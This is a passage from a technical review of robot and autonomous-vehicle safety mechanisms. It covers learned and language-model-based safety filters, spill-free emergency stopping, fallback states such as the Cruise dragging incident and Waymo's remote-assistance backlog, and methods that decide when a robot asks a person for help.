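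The filter was still necessary after training on better demonstrations. When the researchers switched it off, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80 percent of runs after training on varied paths, and in 65 percent after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 percent.

The robot had no collisions in the 240 filtered runs in the table, which is impressive but consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2 percent. The result is also narrow, because the obstacle stood still and the filter represented only the robot's hand, so it would not have kept the elbow from hitting something.

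A filter can instead treat unfamiliar states as a hazard. Kang describes a function, the Lyapunov density model, that does this with the same backward reasoning as reachability analysis:

G(s, u) = max{ −log P(s, u), min over u′ of G(T(s, u), u′) }

P is how common a state and action are in the training data, so −log P is high for rare ones. G is the highest −log P the machine will have to pass through, even if it chooses its later actions to keep −log P as low as possible. A filter that keeps G below a threshold therefore rejects actions that are common in the data but inevitably lead to rare states.

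The threshold is hard to set. In tests with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a loose threshold let the robot fall over, while a strict one left it standing still. The function must also be learned from the same data, so it can be wrong in the unfamiliar states it is meant to exclude. Kang reports that the function's guarantee then weakens in proportion to the size of the errors.

### Training with the filter in place

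If a policy trains with the filter on, its training data includes the states that follow the filter's corrections. Cinun and Hu trained a four-legged robot this way, by trial and error, to cross a simulated room full of obstacles. Their filter, SAFTER, checks whether the robot could still stop safely. It compares 120 laser readings with the robot's predicted position at 20 moments of a stopping manoeuvre, which gives 2,400 conditions.

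Solving for an action that meets thousands of separate conditions is slow, so SAFTER first combines the margins c₁, c₂, … into one:

h = −(1/κ) log(e^(−κc₁) + e^(−κc₂) + …)

This value is never higher than the smallest margin, so if it is zero or more, every condition holds. This makes the check slightly more cautious than necessary, though less so as κ grows. A direct formula then gives the correction. The whole check took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 when a solver handled the conditions separately.

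During training, the policy also learns how the filter changes its proposals. Suppose the warehouse robot's filter limits acceleration to zero. Raising the proposed acceleration from 0.5 to 1 m/s² then has no effect, and a training method that accounts for the filter will reflect this. A cruder method updates the policy as if every change in the proposal reached the motors, so the policy learns from effects that don't occur.

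Cinun and Hu tested the trained policies on three new simulated maps, each less like the training maps than the one before. The success rates were:

| Training and filter | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34% | 21% | 17% |
| Barrier without a backup plan | 69% | 48% | 34% |
| Backup stop, with a solver | 99% | 75% | 67% |
| SAFTER | 99% | 89% | 61% |
| SAFTER, trained by the cruder method | 90% | 42% | 6% |

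Checking for a safe stop accounts for much of the improvement, since the version with a solver did about as well overall as SAFTER. The method in the last row uses the same filter as SAFTER, so the difference in their results shows how much the training method matters. The policy had also learned to avoid many of the actions the filter would block. On the training maps, it succeeded in 95 percent of runs with the filter off and nearly 100 percent with it on.

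SAFTER's training also penalized the policy for needing corrections, which was less helpful. Removing that penalty raised success from 61 to 76 percent on the most unfamiliar map, though it slightly lowered success on the most familiar one. On a real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 73 and 77 percent of trials on two layouts, with 30 trials on each, while the best of the other methods tested there reached 63 and 17 percent, respectively. With SAFTER, the robot took wider detours and was generally slower than with barriers that had no backup plan.

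With the filter on, 39 percent of SAFTER's runs on the most unfamiliar simulated map still ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. Cinun and Hu's safety proof applies to a simplified model that moves smoothly across a flat surface under continuous control. But the simulated robot walks on four legs, has a sensing range of 5 metres and receives a new command ten times a second.

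## Safety limits for spills, falls and other hazards beyond collision

Most of the filters described so far limit a quantity that engineers can write down, such as distance, speed or force. Many household hazards do not fit that form. Tsai and colleagues describe a desk lamp whose cord is caught on a glass pitcher. A filter that checks only the distance between the robot's arm and the pitcher would let the robot move the lamp as long as the arm stayed clear of the pitcher, and the cord would then drag the pitcher off the table.

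A filter needs a margin that defines failure and a model of what each action will do. For the warehouse robot and its obstacle, each can be written in one line. For the lamp, engineers would have to describe how much slack the cord has, how it loops around the handle, how heavy the pitcher is and how easily it slides. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives other examples, such as pulling a mug out of a cupboard so fast that other dishes fall. Anyone can recognise broken dishes in a photograph, but writing a formula for the states that lead to them is very hard.

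Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to train a network on recordings that include spills and falls. The other is to use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, to identify dangerous objects, and then convert its output into limits on movement.

### Learning which movements end in a spill

Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter uses a world model, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state after any action. A small network, trained on labelled images, computes a margin ℓ(z), which is negative when a failure has occurred, such as sweets lying on the table. The filter applies reachability analysis to z instead of the true state, so V(z) is negative once no action can prevent a failure. Another network learns to estimate V by trial and error within the world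 model's predictions, so this stage requires no further real spills. If a proposed action leads to a predicted value below a small threshold, the filter replaces it with its backup policy's estimate of the safest action.

In one simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have made the task impossible. During a 28-step run, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but ℓ became negative only at the end, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a red block fell, from 36 to 20 percent, and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 percent.

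The researchers then had a real robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of clean lifts and 150 of spills. To get a policy that would reliably make mistakes, they trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end with the opening sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 4 of 15, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be from about 8 to 55 percent.

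When a person steered the arm, the filter intervened selectively. It stopped a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end, only slowed a side-to-side movement with the same grip, and did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. When the researchers replayed a movement known to cause spills, sweets fell out of both the Classic and the Peanut M&M's bags. With the Classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the vision network recognised the similarity between the bags, but the part that predicts movement had only learned how a Skittles bag behaves.

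### Predicted safety where there are no data

A world model trained on few failures may be unable to predict one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that has to avoid two areas, one of which it never enters in the training recordings. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that area, the car in the prediction suddenly jumped to a safe place elsewhere.

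The filter's search for the safest action makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose all ten available actions would end in failure, and the model has a 10 percent chance of wrongly predicting that any given one is safe. If these errors are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one action will look safe and the filter will choose it.

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, treats a highly uncertain prediction as a failure. It uses an ensemble of K networks, each of which predicts a range for the next latent state. The uncertainty is

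u = H(average of the K predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. Suppose five networks predict how far a block will slide. If the slide is naturally variable and all five predict the same wide range, u is zero. If each predicts a different narrow range, u is high, which suggests that the networks lack data. It can reach at most log K, or about 1.6 for five networks.

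The filter then replaces the margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

which is negative if the model predicts a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. The constant κ sets the weight of the uncertainty. Because reachability works backwards from failures, the filter also avoids states from which every action leads somewhere the model cannot predict. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms but not misses.

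Researchers tested UNISafe on a real arm that pulled a block out of a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed 82 percent of the time with the plain latent filter and 8 percent with UNISafe, even though the researchers had raised the plain filter's threshold to make it intervene sooner. The blocks were in nearly the same arrangement every time, so the result is weak evidence about other towers.

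A simulated version gave the filters a harder job, because the policy could respond to their corrections. The arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. The researchers used one policy trained by trial and error and another trained by imitation, and in some tests they changed the blocks' size, weight and friction:

| Policy and blocks | Failures, no filter | Failures, plain latent filter | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
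|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, usual blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation, usual blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Trial and error, altered blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, altered blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

With the imitation policy, the plain filter did worse than no filter, probably because it replaced some of the policy's actions with backup actions whose safety the world model had overestimated. UNISafe reduced failures in every row and raised the success rate, though it left more tasks unfinished.

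UNISafe's measure of uncertainty separates lack of data from natural variation, which mainly helped the trial-and-error policy finish more runs. With a simpler measure that mixes the two, the policy failed in 18 percent of runs with the usual blocks, slightly less often than with UNISafe's measure, but left 28 percent unfinished.

UNISafe helps most when the data contains few failures. In another test with the simulated car, the researchers combined 1,000 careful drives with a varying number of random ones, some of which entered the danger area. With no random drives, the plain filter had a balanced accuracy of 50 percent at telling safe states from unsafe ones, no better than guessing, while UNISafe had 84 percent. With 500 random drives, both reached 97 percent.

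UNISafe shares the main weakness of other ensembles, which is that all the networks can make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even where uncertainty is low. When UNISafe's backup action is too uncertain, the system halts and a person has to take over, which helps only if halting is safe.

### One filter for several robots

Engineers normally retrain such a filter for each type of robot, because the same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle that another's would miss. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested whether one filter could serve several two-armed robots, including one absent from its training. They used collisions as the hazard, which makes failures easy to measure.

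CrossSafe describes a robot as a list of its moving parts, with the position and speed of each. It scores the safety of each part and combines the scores into roughly the lowest of them, so it can handle arms with different numbers of joints. The researchers trained it five times, leaving out a different robot each time, and tested every version on five simulated tasks. They always put an obstacle in the robot's path, and the planner that proposed the movements ignored it. The share of runs with a collision was:

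| Robot | No filter | Filter, robot included in training | Filter, robot left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

Some knowledge of how to avoid collisions therefore carried over to new robots. But on a robot left out of training, more than three quarters of the original collisions remained, and on Piper the filter made collisions more common. Everyday collision rates would be lower, because an obstacle is not always in the way. The filter also reduced the planner's task success from 32 percent to 24 percent on robots in training and to 29 percent on robots left out of training.

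The tests took place entirely in simulation, where the robot can wait for each check to finish. One full check took 73 milliseconds, but the controller was meant to issue a command every 40 milliseconds. CrossSafe has no formal guarantee, and its results do not show how well a shared filter would prevent spills or falls. For now, a robot with such a filter would still need other protection against collisions.

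### Turning common sense into limits on movement

A learned filter can prevent only the kinds of failure that its developers have recorded or that its uncertainty measure happens to flag. Language models are trained on text that describes many more hazards than any laboratory could stage. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this information in a "semantic safety filter".

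Their system builds a 3D map from depth-camera images and labels each object in it. A language model receives the labels, a description of the scene and the name of the object the robot is holding. For a cup of water near a laptop, the model outputs three constraints: the cup should not go above the laptop, the robot should be cautious near the laptop, and the robot's hand should not tilt.

Software then converts each answer into a limit. For "above", it copies the laptop's measured points upwards, beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth closed shape around both sets. In the simplest case, with the hand at position (x, y, z) relative to the centre of the shape, the barrier function is

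h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1

where a, b and c are half the shape's width, depth and height. If a is 20 centimetres and the hand is level with the centre but 30 centimetres to one side, h is 1.25 and the hand is in the permitted region. At 10 centimetres, h is −0.75 and the hand is in the forbidden one. "Caution" makes the filter reduce the speed at which h may shrink.

In tests on a real arm, the robot was allowed to carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. Tsai and colleagues describe how the same approach, in a kitchen, kept the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. A filter that only measured distances would have treated these objects alike.

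The language model in this design receives labels instead of pictures. In the lamp example, the labels would be "lamp", "pitcher" and "table" whether or not the cord was caught, so the model's answers would give no reason to treat the two scenes differently. A rule based only on the current scene can also miss what happened earlier. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth, is interrupted while rinsing it and later has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not paint remains inside.

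### From a warning sign to a forbidden area

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system for robots that move around a building without a map or a list of local hazards. CORE gives camera images directly to a vision-language model, which classifies areas as safe or unsafe using four relations (on, near, around and between). For example, the model's output might allow travel on the floor but exclude the area around a wet-floor sign or between two traffic cones.

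This could partly make up for the warehouse robot's missing friction sensor, provided that someone has put out a sign.

Another network finds the named objects in the image, and a depth camera locates them on a grid of 20-centimetre squares. As the robot moves, CORE counts how often each square appears safe or unsafe:

P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

It treats a square as safe if this share is at least 0.5, so a square that looked unsafe in four observations out of ten still counts as safe. A higher threshold would be more cautious but close off more of the floor. A barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe area.

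In 60 simulated runs, half of the tasks sent the robot towards a place it should avoid. CORE prevented 93 percent of these violations. Rules that a language model wrote before the robot saw the scene prevented 17 percent, and a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none. CORE also completed 97 percent of the tasks that had a safe route.

The researchers then ran 30 laboratory trials with Spot, a four-legged robot. CORE succeeded in 26, with two failures among the 15 safe tasks and two among the 15 unsafe ones. In one failure, the vision-language model's rule was too strict and blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries. The barrier function enforced every boundary it received, so better control would not have prevented any of the failures.

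### How well models recognise hazards

Ravichandran and colleagues also tested how well several openly available models name safe and unsafe areas, using 100 images from their experiments. The times are for a powerful graphics processor, and the last column gives the distance the warehouse robot would cover in that time at 2 metres per second:

| Model | Safe areas correct | Unsafe areas correct | Time per answer | Distance covered |
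|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s | 4.4 m |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s | 8.2 m |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s | 53 m |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s | 12 m |

CORE uses Gemma 3 27B. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering raised its score on unsafe areas from 77 to 85 percent and on safe areas from 61 to 91 percent, but took 1.3 seconds longer. In simulation, some of CORE's failures occurred because the model identified a hazard too late.

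A robot usually gets several looks at a hazard, but a model that misreads an unusual warning sign once will probably misread it again. If its errors were independent, a model that recognised 85 percent of hazards at each look would miss only about 0.3 percent after three looks. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for repeated errors by assuming a lower detection rate and setting aside part of the permitted risk for scenes the model cannot read at all. They calculate that at least 90 percent of journeys will be safe if those allowances are large enough. The allowances are based on images from the same experiments, so the 90 percent figure may not hold in a different building.

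These models are small enough that they might run on a computer the robot carries, and the strongest commercial models would probably score higher. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests knowledge of a broader range of hazards. Its scenarios draw on real scenes and hospital injury reports, according to Tsai and colleagues. Even with a perfect score on such a benchmark, a robot would still have to locate the hazard and respond in time. In CORE's trials with the real robot, only one of the four failures came from the rule itself.

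### When the safeguard is also a learned model

One objection to both approaches is that they protect one learned model with another. The safeguard can also encounter unfamiliar conditions, as the latent filter did with the M&M's bags, and may do so at the same time as the policy. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 100, and a filter catches nine in ten of these mistakes. If the filter's misses are independent of the cause of the mistake, harm occurs once in 1,000 tasks. If half of the mistakes have a cause that also makes the filter fail, harm occurs about once in 180 tasks.

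Shared components make this more likely. CrossSafe, for example, gets its scene description from the vision network of HoloBrain-0, a VLA. In the tests, a conventional planner proposed the movements. If a robot used HoloBrain-0 as its policy instead, one blind spot in the vision network could cause errors in both the policy and the filter.

Tsai and colleagues reply that a safeguard can use separate evidence where practical and treat an unresolved fact as unknown instead of safe. If the robot cannot find out where the lamp's cord goes, even by looking again or asking the user, it should leave the lamp alone or move it only in a way that is safe whichever way the cord runs. They also propose testing directly whether a safeguard takes the cord into account, by changing the cord's path while keeping the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same.

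The paper that makes these proposals reports no experiments. UNISafe provides some evidence for the cautious default. Treating uncertain predictions as failures greatly reduced accidents, but it also left up to 31 percent of tasks unfinished. False alarms do little harm if they only cause a delay, but a latent filter replaces the blocked action with a learned one, which may be worse.

A cautious default works only when something reveals the uncertainty, so robots also need separate sources of evidence. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could detect the cord tightening even if the camera could not see it. If another robot reported slipping wheels, the warehouse robot would have reason to slow down even if all its networks predicted a normal stop.

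## Stopping, falling back and asking for help

When a monitor raises an alarm, or a filter finds no acceptable action, the machine needs a fallback, which is something to do instead of its task. The usual choice is to stop. A fallback protects people only if a suitable action exists, the machine can complete it before harm occurs, and both the action and the state it leads to are safe in the present context. The timing requirement is

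t_detect + t_decide + t_act ≤ t_harm

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out, and t_harm is the time left before the harm.

The warehouse robot, moving at 2 metres per second with 2 metres of clear floor ahead, can stop in time on a dry floor but not on a wet one. Even if it stops in time, it can be dangerous if it blocks a fire exit or stands in the path of a forklift.

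Tsai and colleagues call it safe non-completion when a task fails but the protection holds. They want tests to distinguish this from unsafe failure and from needless refusal, since a robot that refuses every job would otherwise look very safe.

### Stopping with an open container

When a robot stops fast, what it is carrying can cause harm. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested this with a robot arm holding an open cylinder, 80 millimetres wide inside and filled with water to a height of 100 millimetres. They triggered an emergency stop when the arm was moving at about half a metre per second.

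Their method models the water as a pendulum whose rod stays at right angles to the water's surface. For this container the rod is 21 millimetres long, which means the water rocks about 3.4 times a second. The software repeatedly computes the quickest stop that keeps the surface nearly level relative to the container:

|θ_water − θ_container| ≤ θ_max

The arm can tilt the container as it brakes, much as a waiter tilts a tray. The software computes stopping movements continuously, so one is ready when the alarm goes off.

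The researchers set a limit of 5 degrees and compared their method with a stop that ignored the water but had the same penalty for jerky movement. They also gave their own method the wrong rod length on purpose:

| Method | Stopping time | Largest tilt of the water |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the water | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Correct model | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Rod 50% too long | 0.86 s | 8.1° |
| Rod 50% too short | 0.99 s | 1.8° |

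Without the model, the water rose 16.4 millimetres up one side and spilled. Preventing the spill took only 0.14 seconds more, but a robot must start braking early enough to have that time.

A vehicle that can't lean its load needs more distance to stop without spilling it. Under steady braking at a rate a, the surface of a liquid tilts by arctan(a/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a limit of 5 degrees allows braking at about 0.86 m/s². At 2 metres per second, the warehouse robot would need 2.9 metres to stop with an open container, compared with 1.6 metres normally on a dry floor and 2.6 on a wet one. If it started braking suddenly, the liquid would slosh, and the robot would need still more distance to stay within the limit. If the robot notices a person too late to avoid both a collision and a spill, Tsai and colleagues would have it avoid the person first and then limit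 the spill.

Hynninen and Kyrki's method assumes that the water is level relative to the container when the stop begins, so the ordinary motion planner must already prevent sloshing. A learned policy that moves the container jerkily would break this assumption. The method also treats every direction of movement as equally hazardous, so the arm could swerve towards a person while keeping the water level. The pendulum model suits simple shapes such as cylinders better than real mugs.

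### Robots that fall when they stop

An emergency stop on an industrial machine commonly cuts power to the motors, immediately or after a controlled halt. Brakes then hold a robot arm's joints in place, but a two-legged robot falls over without power and may land on the person the stop was meant to protect.

Keeping the power on and freezing the joints doesn't solve the problem. In a simple model of walking, a robot whose centre of mass is at height h and moving forward at speed v comes to rest if it puts a foot this far ahead of its centre of mass:

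x = v√(h/g)

A walking robot moving at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass 0.8 metres high must place its foot about 29 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass to stop. A robot with one foot in the air may therefore need another step before it can stop, and a box on the floor can block the spot where that step should land. Tsai and colleagues mention learned monitors that estimate whether a humanoid can still stop safely, so that the robot can act while a safe stop is still possible.

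ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, was still in development in 2025.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers of driverless cars call the goal of a fallback the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may reach it by pulling over or stopping in its lane. If the car is designed to drive without a person ready to take over, the software has to bring it to this state on its own.

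Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" need not have the lowest risk of all the available options, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. A car is usually safer at the side of the road than in a traffic lane, but moving there can itself be dangerous.

This happened in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023, with a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her into the taxi's path. Koopman reconstructs what followed from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned:

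| Time after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the event as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to a final stop |

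The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because her body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle's movement. Otherwise, it could have continued for as much as 100 feet.

The taxi had already stopped, and staying still would have been much safer for her than moving again. The software misjudged the context and pulled over, which makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the lane. The laser sensors had a poor view of the area right next to the car, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. An error in the map also contributed to the decision to move.

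Koopman argues that once the taxi had lost track of a pedestrian who had probably just been struck, it should have stayed still until remote staff approved any movement. The staff connected about three seconds after it first stopped, so waiting for them would have blocked the lane only briefly. Staying still was the better default when the software had lost track of a person, though it can be the wrong choice in other situations, such as when a car has stopped on a railway crossing.

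According to the investigators, the taxi would not have hit her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit later that month, partly over how the company had reported the crash. A law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state, found that staff had relied on a video to show regulators the dragging and had not pointed it out. Internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the video clearly.

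### Choosing a fallback while there is still a choice

An autonomous system may not have time to work out which fallback suits a scene. The vision-language model in CORE, the system that interprets warning signs, took 4.1 seconds per answer.

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) split the decision about whether and how to fall back into two stages. A fast detector checks whether the current observation is unlike familiar ones. If it is, a slower language model determines whether the difference matters and which fallback to use. Until the model finishes, the controller permits only movements that keep all the candidate fallbacks possible.

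Suppose the warehouse robot could either stop in the aisle or turn into an empty bay 6 metres ahead. At 2 metres per second, it would pass the bay after 3 seconds, before the slow model had answered. It would have to average less than 1.5 metres per second to keep the bay as an option, and go slightly slower still to make the turn. Slowing down therefore gives the robot more choices as well as a shorter stopping distance. But the arrangement depends on the fast detector and can't help if every fallback on the list is unsafe.

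Tsai and colleagues describe a newer approach, Predictive Semantic Safety (2026), in which a vision-language model predicts physical events and the system checks whether a backup manoeuvre will remain possible. They warn that a fast safety layer still needs the right information from the slow one. For instance, if the slow layer has detected that a cup is full, the fast layer should have a lower braking limit before an emergency begins.

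### When to ask a person

A machine can also ask someone what to do. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues present KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, the method that sets thresholds for some runtime monitors, to decide when a robot should ask. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. On test scenes with known answers, engineers calculate

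score = 1 − P(right option)

With 99 such scenes and a target error rate of 10 percent, the threshold q is the 90th smallest score. In use, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. It acts if only one option remains, and otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose q is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 20 percent to remain under consideration. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in a microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the model might give them 48 and 42 percent. Both options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the model gave the plastic bowl 93 percent, the robot would use it without asking.

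In conditions like those in the test scenes, the set contains the right option at least 90 percent of the time on average. As with the monitors, this guarantee weakens when conditions change. If an unfamiliar bowl leads the model to give 95 percent to the wrong option, the robot acts on it without asking for help.

One response is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and Bajcsy, 2025) does this using a person's corrections, even though they arrive only some of the time. The robot asks for help more often when its predictions start to disagree with the person. The threshold adapts only after some errors have occurred, so the method suits tasks in which early mistakes do little harm.

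In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues studied game-playing programs that had learned the wrong goal. In one game, the coin was always beside the right-hand wall during training, so a program could learn to run to the wall instead of the coin. Elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs were poor at recognising when to ask for help. A simple rule of asking when a level took unusually long worked better. A household robot could use the same rule when it can't open a drawer, but the rule wouldn't help it avoid a collision, because there is no unusual delay beforehand.

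It also matters who answers. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who bars a robot from a room and a guest who later asks it to fetch something from there. The guest's request is a valid proposal for a task but shouldn't cancel the restriction. They propose giving a robot its protections and its tasks as separate inputs, with an independent check on who may change a protection.

### Remote help for driverless cars

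Driverless taxi companies employ remote assistants, who answer queries from a vehicle's software or suggest what the vehicle should do. They usually don't steer or brake, though Tesla says its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Messages typically take 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a vehicle and an assistance centre in the US, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad.

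If signals between a car and a remote assistant take 250 milliseconds each way, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers 5.6 metres before even an instant answer could reach it. If the assistant needs five seconds to understand the scene, the car covers more than 60 metres. Remote help is therefore of little use in an emergency unless the vehicle can first reach a state where it can wait safely.

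*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven US autonomous vehicle companies. Reported average one-way connection delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company's worst case was 500. Several companies said their vehicles often respond to a lost or slow connection by seeking a minimal risk condition. None would disclose how often its vehicles receive remote help, which makes it hard to judge how much their safety depends on that help.

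A remote assistant can also answer promptly but wrongly. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

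All seven companies had told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows that this safeguard can fail. A safer design would treat the reply as further evidence instead of a final decision. Suppose the car's own estimate is a 90 percent chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives

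P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A 32 percent chance of passing a bus with active signals is still far too high, so the car should keep waiting and perhaps ask a second assistant.

### Many requests at once

Remote assistance depends on most vehicles not needing help at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply.

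Waymo (2026) told California regulators in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours passed without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed, which left some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the regulator classes as needing outside help. Waymo cautions that these include stops caused by congestion and other drivers. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could usually handle a dark signal, but waiting for confirmation created a separate hazard.

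The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

Such a backlog can form quickly. If 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 8,400 requests an hour. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, the assistants are busy about 36 percent of the time. If a power cut then adds 8,000 requests an hour, the total of 11,000 exceeds their capacity by 2,600, and after half an hour 1,300 cars are waiting. A new request then takes more than nine minutes to reach an assistant. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published its request rates.

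The event that makes a vehicle ask for help can also cut its connection to the people who would help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. An earthquake could do the same and also leave rubble on the roads. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

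Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as having no power. Cars in a marked region have more context and need to ask for help less often. One person's decision can replace hundreds of separate answers, which is a good remedy for a hazard that many cars share. But one mistaken label could affect the whole fleet, and the label doesn't resolve problems specific to an intersection, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

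### The theory of asking before an irreversible mistake

Much of the theory of learning by trial and error assumes that a machine can recover from any mistake, so it can try every action and keep the best. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. At each step t, the agent receives an input xₜ and either chooses an action aₜ or asks a mentor. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the chance of avoiding it at every step:

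μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T)

A small risk per decision becomes a large risk over many decisions. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If each decision independently carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the robot would have less than a 3 percent chance of getting through the hour without one. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the risk per decision would have to be below about 1 in 3.6 million.

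The researchers first proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, an agent can approach the mentor's level of safety while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps. For example, if the agent asked T^(3/4) questions in T steps, it would ask in 10 percent of 10,000 steps but in only about 3 percent of a million.

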